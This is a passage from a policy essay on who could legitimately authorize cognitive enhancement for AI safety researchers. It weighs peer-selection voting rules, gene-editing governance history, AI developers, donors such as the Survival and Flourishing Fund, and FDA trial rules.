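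Later work found that the permutation rule does better in easier conditions. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) raises the guarantee to two-thirds if everyone casts exactly one vote, and *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014) brings it close to three-quarters if the front-runner has many votes. *Impartial Selection with Predictions* (2025) proposes giving the rule an outside forecast of who the best candidates are, while limiting the damage if the forecast is wrong.

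### What an impartial rule can't fix

These rules would remove the most basic objection to self-selection, that applicants would vote tactically to get themselves in. The clinic could easily adopt one. But the guarantees assume that an applicant cares only about her own place and otherwise votes honestly. In a small field where many applicants are friends, they may also vote to help each other.

Under the two-group rule, two friends who agree to vote for each other both benefit whenever they land in different groups. Alon and colleagues showed how little a rule can guarantee if it must also prevent pairs of applicants from gaining together. With 200 applicants and 20 places, such a rule can't guarantee more than 20/199 of the best vote total. Drawing names at random guarantees 20/200, so a community worried about pacts might as well hold a lottery.

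Friendship is a problem even without a pact. In Bloch and colleagues' model, each candidate would rather see a friend win than a stranger, and a stranger than an enemy, regardless of who deserves to win. If the organizer doesn't know who is friends with whom, no rule can both make honesty everyone's best policy and always choose a deserving candidate when there is one. If she does know, she can judge each candidate by relying only on people who are neutral about that candidate. This works as long as every pair of candidates has at least one colleague who is neutral about both.

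The clinic could therefore ask applicants to declare their friendships, feuds and shared employers, and then ignore votes between people with these ties. In a field as small as AI safety, that might leave some applicants with very few voters. Some applicants also might not declare their feuds honestly.

Letting researchers select each other could also reward conformity. The US National Science Foundation once asked applicants to one of its programmes to review each other's proposals, and an applicant's own chances depended partly on how well her reviews agreed with other people's. Fischer and Klimm note that the scheme was deliberately not impartial. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), one analysis of the pilot found that it favoured uncontroversial proposals and that two applicants working together could do significant harm. The designers of the original scheme had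 worried that it might lead to "conservative mediocrity". Rewarding agreement would be especially bad in alignment, where the person who turns out to be right might be someone most colleagues now think is wrong.

An impartial rule can't correct a prejudice that all the voters share, because it treats votes as the measure of quality. If nearly everyone votes for rationalists, rationalists will be elected. The rule also gives no vote to the cancer biologist or anyone else outside the two hundred. Rules of this kind start from a fixed list of people who are both voters and candidates, so someone must first decide who is on it.

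### A scientific community tries to enforce a rule

Even if the community agreed on fair rules for first access, it would still need people to follow them. Researchers who lost the vote could find a surgeon abroad, as Phil Kennedy did in Belize. The recent history of gene editing gives some idea of whether researchers would comply.

In December 2015, science academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing. David Baltimore chaired the twelve-member organizing committee, which also included Paul Berg. Both were veterans of Asilomar. In its statement, published as the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the committee said that using heritable editing in patients would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate.

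The second condition required public agreement, which went further than anything the scientists at Asilomar had accepted. But the committee did not say how to measure a consensus or who would declare one. It also acknowledged each nation's authority to regulate within its own borders. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* pointed out that the summit was not designed to produce a consensus even among its participants, and that the organizers had released the statement themselves.

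Three years later, as a second summit met in Hong Kong, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A court later revealed a third child. The organizers called the work irresponsible and a breach of international norms, and asked for an independent assessment, but had no power to do more. The Chinese state punished He with three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan (then about $430,000).

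The 2018 committee also changed the norm. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) still opposed clinical trials for now, but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards them. Its criteria for the future included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and "attention to societal effects", but not broad societal consensus. Five people, including Baltimore, sat on both committees.

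The organizers had promised the public a say, then dropped the promise, and no outsider could hold them to it. They may have had good reasons, because a worldwide consensus on anything is hard to imagine. But if safety researchers agreed to enhance only twenty people until the public approved, they could revise that limit just as easily.

Some scientists concluded that governments would have to be involved. In 2019, Reints reported in *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* that 18 of them had asked countries to declare publicly that they would not allow heritable genome editing for around five years. In May 2025, gene-editing leaders asked for a ten-year moratorium, according to Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing*. Three organizations in the field repeated the call that November in ISCT's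 *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), which asked for "enforceable global governance".

The informal limits came under more strain in 2026, when a team at Columbia University led by Dieter Egli reported editing human embryos with a more precise technique. The embryos were never meant for a pregnancy, and Egli says ethics committees reviewed the work. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* quotes Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, who said a kind of "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American academic laboratories. She thought the Columbia team might have broken it, especially if other scientists accepted the result. Any unwritten agreement has this weakness, because colleagues can end it by not objecting when someone breaks it.

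Egli's experiment prompted new calls for restraint. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) called for at least a temporary moratorium on heritable editing, but not a ban on laboratory work like Egli's. In August, Smith and Hunt (2026) argued in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* against any use for at least ten years. By October, the bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were asking for standards backed by credible international oversight, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). Scientists and ethicists probably would not keep making these calls if their own agreements were enough.

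Egli thought researchers should supply the evidence and then "let others take over". Knoepfler disagreed and thought scientists should be deeply involved in the discussion. Dawson and Ross, in The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, wrote that researchers can't build such tools and then pretend to be bystanders. Both objections are reasonable, but neither implies that scientists should make the final decision. AI safety researchers could likewise argue for first access as strongly as they like, then leave the decision to someone who isn't applying.

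Informal norms have some value. Scientists everywhere observed the 1974 pause, and Komor credits the gentleman's agreement with some effect. But biologists who break a norm can lose grants, jobs and publications, and He Jiankui also faced a criminal court. An enhanced safety researcher who ignored her colleagues' rules might lose some friends, but she might no longer need those colleagues, and nobody could take the enhancement back.

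### How the community does on the six tests

The safety community has no legal power to license a treatment or to reserve places for its members. A clinic could agree by contract to accept the community's list, but the legal authority would then come from the clinic's permission to operate.

The panel would also be only weakly answerable for its choices. Researchers care what their colleagues think of them, so a panel that chose badly would suffer some embarrassment. But people outside the field could not remove the panel or make it hand over its records, whereas Vermeule's self-judging legislators have to answer to voters.

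Self-selection does worst on independence. An impartial rule stops an applicant from voting herself in, but all the voters still gain if the places stay within their profession, and many have an employer or a friend who would gain too. The simplest remedy is to let people vote only if they have given up any claim to a place, including in later rounds. That would exclude some experts, but plenty of good researchers would presumably be unwilling to have brain surgery anyway.

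The AI safety community can judge research ability better than anyone else, with the reservations above. But it has no special knowledge of surgery, and being good at alignment does not make someone a good judge of how much power twenty people should have.

A panel could easily give public reasons for its choice, but this would be much harder after a vote. A ballot shows how many people preferred a candidate but not why, so a rejected applicant has no reasons to appeal against. Publishing each person's votes with reasons would solve this but might make voters less candid, especially about people they work with. Fischer and Klimm acknowledge a related drawback of the permutation rule, which can't process votes anonymously because it goes through people one at a time. A small panel that gives written reasons would therefore probably serve the applicants better than an election.

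The last test is enforcement and reversal. Experience with gene editing suggests that a community can do little more than condemn a member who breaks its rules.

Of the four decisions, the community has a strong claim to take part only in selection, and even there it should just advise. It could rank the applicants on research ability and leave an independent body to check for favouritism, weigh character and medical risk, and make the final choice. It has no good claim to approve the intervention, because it lacks the medical knowledge, or to decide whether safety researchers should go first, because it would be ruling in its own favour. It could propose what the twenty researchers should work on, but people outside the community should set the limits on their role, because those limits exist partly to protect other people from them.

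The one thing they could do entirely on their own authority is agree that none of them will accept a strong enhancement until someone with a better right to decide says that safety researchers may go first. This would be the closest match to what the biologists did in 1974, though it would be hard to enforce.

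## Could the AI developers or funders who pay for it authorize it?

Few safety researchers could afford experimental brain surgery, so someone else would have to pay for the twenty places, most likely an AI developer that wants better safety research or a wealthy donor who is frightened of AI. Either could stop the project by refusing to fund it, but neither can authorize it just by paying. Funding a project can entitle someone to make some decisions about it, such as choosing the architect of a library, but not others, such as setting the speed limit on a road.

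### Which developers have links to enhancement

OpenAI has the clearest link to enhancement. In January 2026 it announced an investment in Merge Labs, a start-up developing brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives Merge's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", which covers enhancement as well as medicine. OpenAI also promised to work with Merge on AI models for science. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity".

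SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) lists Bain Capital and the entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the other investors and cites reports that the round raised $250 million or slightly more. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* puts Merge's value at roughly $850 million and notes that OpenAI did not disclose its terms.

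Elon Musk also has companies in both industries. He founded Neuralink in 2016 and runs SpaceX, which has an AI division. Vance reports in *The Merge* that Musk expects humans and machines to become one. Neuralink's new trial is purely medical, though, and Silverman reports that people with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis, may be eligible.

Staff move between the industries too. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes resigning in July to join Conduit, which trains AI models to turn brain activity recorded from outside the skull into text. This is one person's job change and doesn't make the two companies partners.

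None of these companies has announced a plan to enhance its safety researchers. But OpenAI now part-owns Merge, a maker of brain interfaces, and employs people who might want one. If OpenAI bought Merge's devices for its staff, Altman would have an interest in both the buyer and the seller. American companies usually handle such conflicts by asking directors with no stake in the deal to approve it. Those directors would be asked to check that OpenAI was not overpaying, but not to decide whether its staff should get the technology before everyone else.

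### What a developer can approve

A developer may spend its own money on research, give employees time off for a trial and decide who uses its unreleased models. Control over the models matters a great deal for the role enhanced researchers could have, because twenty of them who wanted to study a company's best system would need the company's permission. A developer would also be well within its rights to keep every enhanced person away from its systems until a regulator had set rules.

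An AI developer can't license an implant or excuse a surgeon from the rules on human experiments, and it has no standing to speak for people who will never work there. A rich company could still determine who goes first in practice, without claiming any right to do so. If the clinic sells places to the highest bidder and one developer buys all twenty for its alignment team, safety researchers will have gone first. Nobody will have decided that they should, so a cancer biologist who also wanted a place will have no decision to challenge.

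A developer would be buying the places because it believes a few enhanced people could do something decisive, so it can't then describe the places as an ordinary perk. The company might reply that it regularly buys scarce things for its employees, including computer chips that other researchers want. That is a fair defense of buying chips, but it doesn't justify a purchase made for this reason.

### When the offer comes from an employer

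In 2017 Three Square Market, a vending-technology company in Wisconsin, offered its employees a chip the size of a grain of rice, which a piercer would inject into the hand. It opened doors and paid for snacks. About 50 of the 80 people at headquarters volunteered. A 2006 Wisconsin law already made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implanted. Still, if more than half an office will accept an implant for such a small convenience, a large rise in intelligence would presumably be hard to turn down.

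A developer could obey a law like Wisconsin's and still put its staff under pressure. If ten people on an alignment team of fifteen take the treatment, the other five will soon look slow, and a manager who promotes on results will promote the ten without meaning to punish anyone. Leaving is expensive because AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in shares that vest over several years. A foreign researcher whose visa depends on her job may also have to leave the country.

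American employment law would protect employees a little. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits the medical examinations that an employer may demand, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 generally forbids employers to ask for genetic information. Congress wrote these laws mainly to stop people losing jobs because of an illness or their genes. They offer much less protection to an employee who falls behind because she has not been enhanced.

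Keeping applications secret from managers would reduce the pressure, but probably not for long, since colleagues would notice a month's absence and a shaved head.

Employees might also lose control of what the device records. Bashkansky imagines wearing a headband in 2027 that turns her thoughts into instructions for an AI agent, which she expects to feel like magic. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate at lunch the next day, and the agent starts updating a graph for her to show him. A safety researcher wearing such a headband might instead be wondering whether to report her employer to a regulator. If the employer runs the software, it could have a record of that thought before she has decided what to do.

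An implant also needs maintenance, which its maker may stop providing. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an experimental implant that warned her of seizures. Its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device even though she had tried to buy it. Second Sight, which made an artificial retina, stopped supporting it around 2020 and left more than 350 people with obsolete hardware in their eyes. An enhanced employee who resigned could likewise lose access to software updates and to the only surgeons who understood her implant. An emulated employee would be worse off, because the company might own the computer she runs on, and she would need its help to leave.

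This dependence is especially bad for safety researchers, because part of their job is to tell their employer to stop. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI apologized and dropped the terms. Few employees would refuse as he did, and even fewer would if they also depended on their employer to maintain part of their brain.

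Developers might have the opposite worry, that enhanced employees would be too free to leave. Most of the large American developers are in California, whose courts won't enforce an agreement not to join a competitor. A company could pay for an employee's treatment and then lose her to a rival. It therefore has a commercial reason to find another way to keep her, and a maintenance contract would work very well.

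### Companies with a duty to the public

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting this balance wrong, so everyone else the company affects must rely on those shareholders to sue.

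Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described in 2023 as a small group of people who own no shares in Anthropic and who gain, in stages, the power to elect a majority of its directors. This arrangement has an advantage over an ordinary company board. If Anthropic wanted to buy the twenty places for its own staff, the trustees would make no money by agreeing, and they could eventually replace directors who ignored their objections.

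Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no mandate from the public. Anthropic chose the first trustees, the trustees choose their successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. A trustee who manages an orphan's money also has a duty to someone who didn't choose her, but the orphan's guardian can take her to court. Members of the public have no such power over Anthropic's trustees.

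A board with a duty to the public may also be unable to make its decisions last. In November 2023 the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, whose duty was to humanity, not investors, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had full legal power to dismiss him but could not enforce the decision against their own staff. A board that tried to take enhanced employees off a project might have the same trouble, since those would be the people the company most needed to keep.

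Developers have experimented with asking the public how AI should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The next year it added one principle from this research, on respecting the rights of disabled people, to the rules for its commercial model Claude 3. Also in 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways of collecting public views.

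A company that consulted the public about enhancement would learn a lot, particularly about objections its staff had not considered. But the responses would only be advice, because the company would write the question and decide which answers to use. Even if a thousand people all said no, they could not stop it. To get anything like a mandate, the company would have to promise in advance to obey the result, and someone else would need the power to enforce that promise.

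### How developers do on the six tests

A developer has legal power over its money and its models, but not over the treatment. It answers to shareholders and, to some extent, to customers and staff. Everyone else can do little except ask for a law. The developer is even less independent than the research community, because it would gain a more productive workforce and possibly a profit on its stake in the company that made the device.

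Developers' strongest qualification is their competence, at least in judging what role enhanced researchers should have. The people who build an unreleased model know more than anyone else about what twenty very clever people could do with it, though they have no special knowledge of brain surgery. A developer could publish its reasons for an enhancement programme, but it would have commercial motives for secrecy, and outsiders who objected to the reasons would have no way to appeal.

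A developer can only partly enforce the terms of its authorization. It can cut off an enhanced employee's access to its models within minutes, unless she has found a way around the controls, but it can't reverse her enhancement or stop a competitor from hiring her.

A developer therefore has a legitimate role in only one of the four decisions, and that role is mainly the right to refuse enhanced researchers access to its models. If it lets them in, someone independent of the company should limit what they may do there. The developer has no good claim to decide on the intervention or on priority. It would also be a poor choice to select the researchers, because it would be tempted to pick those least likely to embarrass it.

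### A donor's grant round

A donor might seem a better candidate than a developer because it has no models to sell. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives largely to work on AI risk, opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an estimated $2 million to $4 million to give. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The Fund argues that intelligence enhancement could help humans "keep pace with AI", but Yudkowsky and Soares reject that hope. The Fund planned to announce recommendations by the end of November and pay grants by the end of March 2027.

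The round funds technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the results. It reserves nothing for safety researchers, and its $4 million would not enhance anybody. Paying a laboratory to test gene editors on cells in a dish needs far less authority than opening the clinic would. The round is interesting mainly because it shows how donors decide.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains the method, which Tallinn and the Fund also use for the enhancement round. Together with the Fund's current rules, it describes roughly these steps:

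1. An application normally needs a small advance grant from a "speculator", someone trusted whom Tallinn or an adviser to the Fund has chosen. More than 95% of the applications in past rounds received one.
2. The Fund, together with Tallinn, invites a group of recommenders. For each applicant, every recommender enters a curve showing how much good they think each further dollar would do, and they revise the curves after talking to one another.
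3. Tallinn enters curves of his own, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct more of the money.
4. Software uses the curves to simulate many ways of delegating the budget and works out an amount for each applicant.
5. Tallinn can adjust the amounts, and he remains free to fund projects that the process did not endorse.

He even decides the size of the budget. In 2025 the Fund expected to recommend between $10 million and $20 million but recommended $34.33 million.

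The method favours a project that excites one recommender over a project that everybody quite likes. In 2025 it led to a $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio that at least two recommenders publicly disowned. The Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish* describes Ovelle as a reproductive medicine start-up, and Ovelle's chief scientific officer hopes to grow healthy eggs and sperm for infertile people. The same ability would remove one of the obstacles to engineering embryos. Backing one person's enthusiasm is a sensible way to find good research that an ordinary committee would reject as strange, but it would be a bad way to authorize first access, because one enthusiast should not be able to override two people who are alarmed.

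The people involved also know each other well. The 2025 recommenders included Nate Soares, who co-wrote the case for enhanced researchers, and Malo Bourgon. Both are leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was recommended for about $1.6 million in the same round. Nearly all of that came from recommenders on a different track from theirs, so the two men were not simply funding their own institute. But a researcher whom this circle disliked might have few other places to ask.

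### "A defection against society"

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the recommenders for the enhancement round, also founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, a non-profit that, according to Mother Jones (2026), exists to build a case for editing human embryos. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he openly says he wants to speed up strong enhancement. He also warns applicants that he has no final say over grants and would probably not recommend anyone he hadn't spoken to.

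In the same post, he warns that leaving other people out could count as "a defection against society / humanity". He also predicts that a project that did so would get much less talent, money and freedom from regulators, and would probably fail.

The principle is admirable, but the prediction is not very reassuring. A project could consult nobody and still succeed if a single donor supplied enough of the missing money and a small country that wanted investment allowed the work. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the work "plausibly should go slower" if society turns against enhancement, but the grant process gives society no way to tell Tallinn that it has.

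The Survival and Flourishing Fund does attach some conditions in the public interest. By default, grantees must release their intellectual property for anyone to use, which would make it harder for one company to own a treatment. Its *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* also requires applicants to explain how they would address fair distribution, and suggests consulting disability advocates or setting quotas. These conditions are better than those most investors impose. However, the answers go to people whom Tallinn helped to choose, and a disability advocate who objected to an answer would have no part in judging it.

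### Investors and embryo editing

Much more private money has gone into companies that want to edit embryos. Embryo editing can't give a working researcher first access to enhancement, but it shows what happens when investors pay for nearly all of a controversial field.

San Francisco-based Preventive raised almost $30 million in 2025 from investors including Altman, his husband and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. That is roughly ten times the size of Tallinn's round. 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, adds that Nucleus Genomics, an embryo-screening company, is paying for academic research on editing eggs, sperm and embryos and hopes to sell the technology eventually.

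Congress bars federal funding for research on embryo editing, and Mother Jones points out that this leaves private investors in charge of its direction. If the National Institutes of Health paid for it, panels of scientists would review the proposals and legislators could question the officials who approved them. The ban keeps taxpayers' money out of research that many of them think is wrong, but it also removes one of the main ways their representatives could have steered that research.

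The companies say they only want to prevent disease. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, said the company drew the line there. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, told Mother Jones that she wouldn't take the entrepreneurs at their word, because a lot of the money comes from people who are ultimately interested in intelligence.

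The size of the market gives some support to her suspicion. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites an analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that editing might help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Investors can't expect much of a return from so few births. Max Berry, the co-founder of another biotech company, said on a slide at a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that editing of this kind was only for enhancement. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, suggests that doctors might also repair embryos for couples who produce very few.

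Investors also decide which companies survive. Bootstrap Bio, which Denecke and Korpan founded, closed in late 2025 because it could not raise more money. Denecke had suggested that it might test gene editing on adults in Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. That was probably the nearest anyone had come to trying the plan in his 2023 essay, and it ended without any regulator or voter having to consider it. Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders disagreed about where to operate. Tie soon started Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

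Some investors and founders have cited opinion polls as evidence of public support. Armstrong posted Pew Research Center figures when he announced that he wanted to invest in embryo editing, and Berry showed a Pew survey in which majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. According to Undark, majorities in 16 of those countries also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology in the same survey. People evidently hold mixed views, and citing the more favorable result does not give an investor anyone's permission.

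### Reich and Saunders-Hastings on the power of donors

Americans used to be more suspicious of large gifts. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich describes how John D. Rockefeller asked Congress in 1910 to charter a foundation for the good of mankind. Critics feared that it would give one man's fortune a permanent influence over public life. To win them over, his advisers offered to cap its funds at $100 million and to let a group of senior officials and university presidents veto new trustees. The Senate still did not pass the bill. New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without these conditions.

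Reich thinks the critics had noticed something important, because foundations lack the usual checks on bad decisions. A company that makes bad products loses customers, and a politician who makes bad decisions can lose an election, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters. The people who know its work best are often hoping for another grant, so they seldom criticize it. Because donations get tax relief, other taxpayers also help pay for a rich person's preferences. The tax objection doesn't apply to Preventive's backers, who bought shares rather than donating, but they are no more answerable to the public than a foundation is.

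Reich defends foundations mainly because they can pay for long, risky experiments that companies find unprofitable and politicians find too slow. In his view, if an experiment works, the donor leaves it to voters to look at the results and decide whether their government should adopt the idea.

This is a good defence of Tallinn's grant round, because the public can still say no after work on cell cultures and philosophical papers. It would not justify paying for the twenty places, because carrying out that experiment would make the decision for the public. Nobody could take back the twenty people's abilities, so voters could only refuse to pay for more places.

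Emma Saunders-Hastings, a political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that even generous and effective giving can damage equality between citizens. Donors may end up deciding matters that people should decide together, and they may treat those they help as people whose own judgment does not count.

Both objections apply to a donor who pays to enhance safety researchers for humanity's sake. By paying, she would settle a question about everyone's future and treat everyone as a beneficiary she didn't need to consult. The objections hold even if she means well and is right about AI. If a neighbour breaks into someone's house to repair a dangerous boiler, he does them a favour, but they might still reasonably object that he didn't ask first.

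A donor can pay to put an implant in a researcher's head whether or not anyone else is convinced that it is a good idea. Private citizens often influence public life, but usually not in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares, whom nobody elected, wrote a book to change what governments do, but a book works by persuading people, and readers who are not persuaded can ignore it.

### The case for private money

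The best example in favour of private funders is probably the contraceptive pill. In the 1950s the American government would not pay for research on birth control, and drug companies were afraid of boycotts. Katharine McCormick, a rich widow who had trained as a biologist, gave the researcher Gregory Pincus about $2 million, and in 1960 the FDA approved the pill as a contraceptive. Getting a public mandate would have taken years longer, if it had come at all, and many millions of women have been glad that McCormick didn't wait for one.

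McCormick funded the pill, but the FDA authorized its sale after reviewing the evidence, and every woman could then refuse to take it. The worst part of the story happened in Puerto Rico, where outside control was weakest. Pincus's team ran its large trials there on women who knew that the pill prevented pregnancy but did not know that they were in an experiment. Denecke's interest in Honduras and Preventive's reported interest in working in the United Arab Emirates are uncomfortable for the same reason.

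Another advantage of private money is that people can refuse it. A scientist can decline Tallinn's grant, an employee can decline her company's offer, and a government can still forbid what either wants to do. Private bodies sometimes refuse one another too. The Broad Institute, which licenses important gene-editing tools, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use for editing the human germline. But people who would bear the consequences of the twenty researchers' work are not party to any of these agreements, so they cannot refuse.

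Speed is another argument for private funding. If AI is as dangerous as the proposers believe, waiting for a legislature to fund enhancement might be fatal, and private donors could at least have a treatment ready. This is a convincing reason to let donors fund research, which usually takes longer than deciding whether to use the result. Rumiana Yotova, who studies human rights law at Cambridge, wants governments to agree on standards before a technology reaches private companies, and she doubts that start-ups should decide what becomes available and when. Donors can respect that order without waiting to start, by paying for the research while governments work on the standards.

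### How funders do on the six tests

A funder's legal power extends only to its money. Donors answer to almost nobody, while investors answer to any partners or shareholders they have. Companies answer to the investors who own them, so investors can remove a founder they are unhappy with much more easily than the public can.

A donor is more independent than a developer or an investor, as long as she and her friends don't want first access themselves. Few donors in this field are completely independent. Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and Mother Jones lists several backers of genetic start-ups who are also heavily invested in AI.

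A funder can gain competence by hiring surgeons and alignment researchers to advise her, but she also decides which of them to believe. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is fairly good at publicity for a private donor, since it publishes the amounts it recommends, the names of most recommenders and the fact that some of them disagreed. It does not publish reasons for each grant, and it lists the purpose of most as "general support". Rejected applicants can apply again, but members of the public cannot appeal against a grant they object to.

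Funders can enforce conditions well until they have paid in full. They could release money in stages, set some aside for lifelong medical care, and stop paying if the clinic broke the rules. They would have little power over the clinic after the last payment, or over the twenty researchers at any point.

A funder can therefore stop any of the four decisions from taking effect but has no right to make one on the public's behalf. She may refuse to pay for a treatment she thinks unsafe, or for a selection she thinks corrupt, without explaining herself. She could best use this power by funding research now and stating in every grant that none of the money may be used to enhance a healthy person until a public body has approved the treatment and decided who may go first.

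## Could a national government authorize it?

The clinic can't lawfully fill the twenty places without its government's permission, whoever pays for them. National governments license surgeons, decide which experimental treatments may be used on people, and prosecute those who proceed without the required approval. Nearly all of this power concerns whether a treatment is safe enough, and governments have much less experience deciding who should receive cognitive enhancement first.

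### Permission for a trial in the United States

American law counts a product as a drug or a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body, even if it treats no disease. The FDA therefore has authority over an enhancement implant for a healthy mathematician as well as an implant for a paralysed patient.

A company that wants to test an unapproved brain implant in a trial applies for an investigational device exemption. It has to supply results from laboratory and animal tests, details of how it makes the device, and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an ethics review board must also approve the trial. The first trial usually involves a handful of people, and a pivotal trial like Neuralink's comes later.

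For somatic gene editing, the company files an investigational new drug application instead. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA puts it on hold, for example because participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The FDA also recommends monitoring people for up to 15 years after they receive a gene-editing treatment.

Emulation has no comparable route, and no agency reviews what an operator may do with a copy.

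Outsiders may not hear about a trial until it has started. The FDA won't confirm that it has received an application unless the company has already made it public, and companies don't have to list their earliest trials in the federal trial registry. Gene therapy trials used to be more open, because the NIH committee that turned the Asilomar statement into rules later discussed unusual trials in public. NIH ended those reviews in 2019. A company could therefore get permission to enhance the first safety researcher before voters, or most of Congress, knew it had applied.

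### Weighing the risk to a healthy volunteer

Healthy people often take part in drug trials, usually for money. Regulators allow this because doses start low and the effects normally wear off. Some trials still go badly wrong. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure within hours of receiving a new antibody, though all survived. Regulators have also accepted deliberate harm when it is small and the knowledge is valuable. In 2021, an ethics committee allowed British researchers to infect healthy young volunteers with Covid.

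A brain edit does not wear off, and the FDA's guidance on early gene-therapy trials generally favours patients over healthy volunteers for this reason. The best-known death in such a trial was Jesse Gelsinger's, in 1999. He was 18 and controlled his liver disorder with diet and drugs. The researchers hoped to help babies with a fatal form of it, so he had almost nothing to gain himself.

Existing implants give a rough idea of the surgical danger. When surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease, about 1% to 2% of patients have a bleed that causes symptoms. If an enhancement implant carried the same risk, the chance of at least one such bleed among the twenty would be between 18% and 33%. People with Parkinson's accept this risk for relief from a disabling disease, but regulators have no agreed way to weigh it against making a safety researcher more intelligent.

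The FDA has some experience with non-medical benefits. It has approved breast implants and lasers that replace glasses, and in 2003 it approved growth hormone for healthy children who are very short. So it could probably count a volunteer's own gain in ability in favour of a trial.

The benefit to everyone else is harder to count. Under federal rules, a review board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the trial is expected to produce. It should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks. These criteria leave out both the proposers' main argument, that enhanced researchers would save the world, and the main worry about those researchers, that they would end up controlling it.

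This limit is sensible because a review board can have as few as five members and should not decide the future of humanity. But it also means that the board's approval covers only the intervention.

### Approval does not create a queue

The US rollout of Covid vaccines shows that approving a treatment and deciding who gets it first can be separate decisions. In December 2020 the FDA authorized the country's first Covid vaccine for use in people aged 16 and over. A committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that health workers and nursing-home residents go first. The states made the final decisions about priority, and some departed from the committee's advice.

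No committee has the job of ranking people for enhancement. Review boards must check that researchers choose trial participants fairly, but that rule is mainly meant to stop researchers from shifting risks onto prisoners or the poor. It doesn't let a board decide that one profession deserves an advantage. Unless Congress created a body to set priorities, an approved treatment would probably go first to the people who could pay for it.

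Some researchers might get an enhancement before the FDA approves it for that use. American doctors may generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA never reviewed. If the FDA approved an implant for paralysis and it turned out to also improve healthy people's thinking, a surgeon could offer it to a safety researcher without a trial. The main restraints would be state medical boards and the fear of a lawsuit.

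### Heritable editing in December 2026

Congress has made a much firmer decision about embryos. A short passage in a spending law, *H.R. 5371*, enacted in November 2025, bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for a trial in which researchers intentionally create or modify a human embryo to include a heritable genetic change. The FDA must treat any such application as if it had never arrived, so the trial can't lawfully begin.

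This provision is a rider, an addition to a spending bill, and it expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has included it in the annual bill since fiscal 2016. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it by voice vote, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019). Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* calls it the closest thing the United States has to a policy against heritable modification, and counts more than 40 other countries that ban the practice outright.

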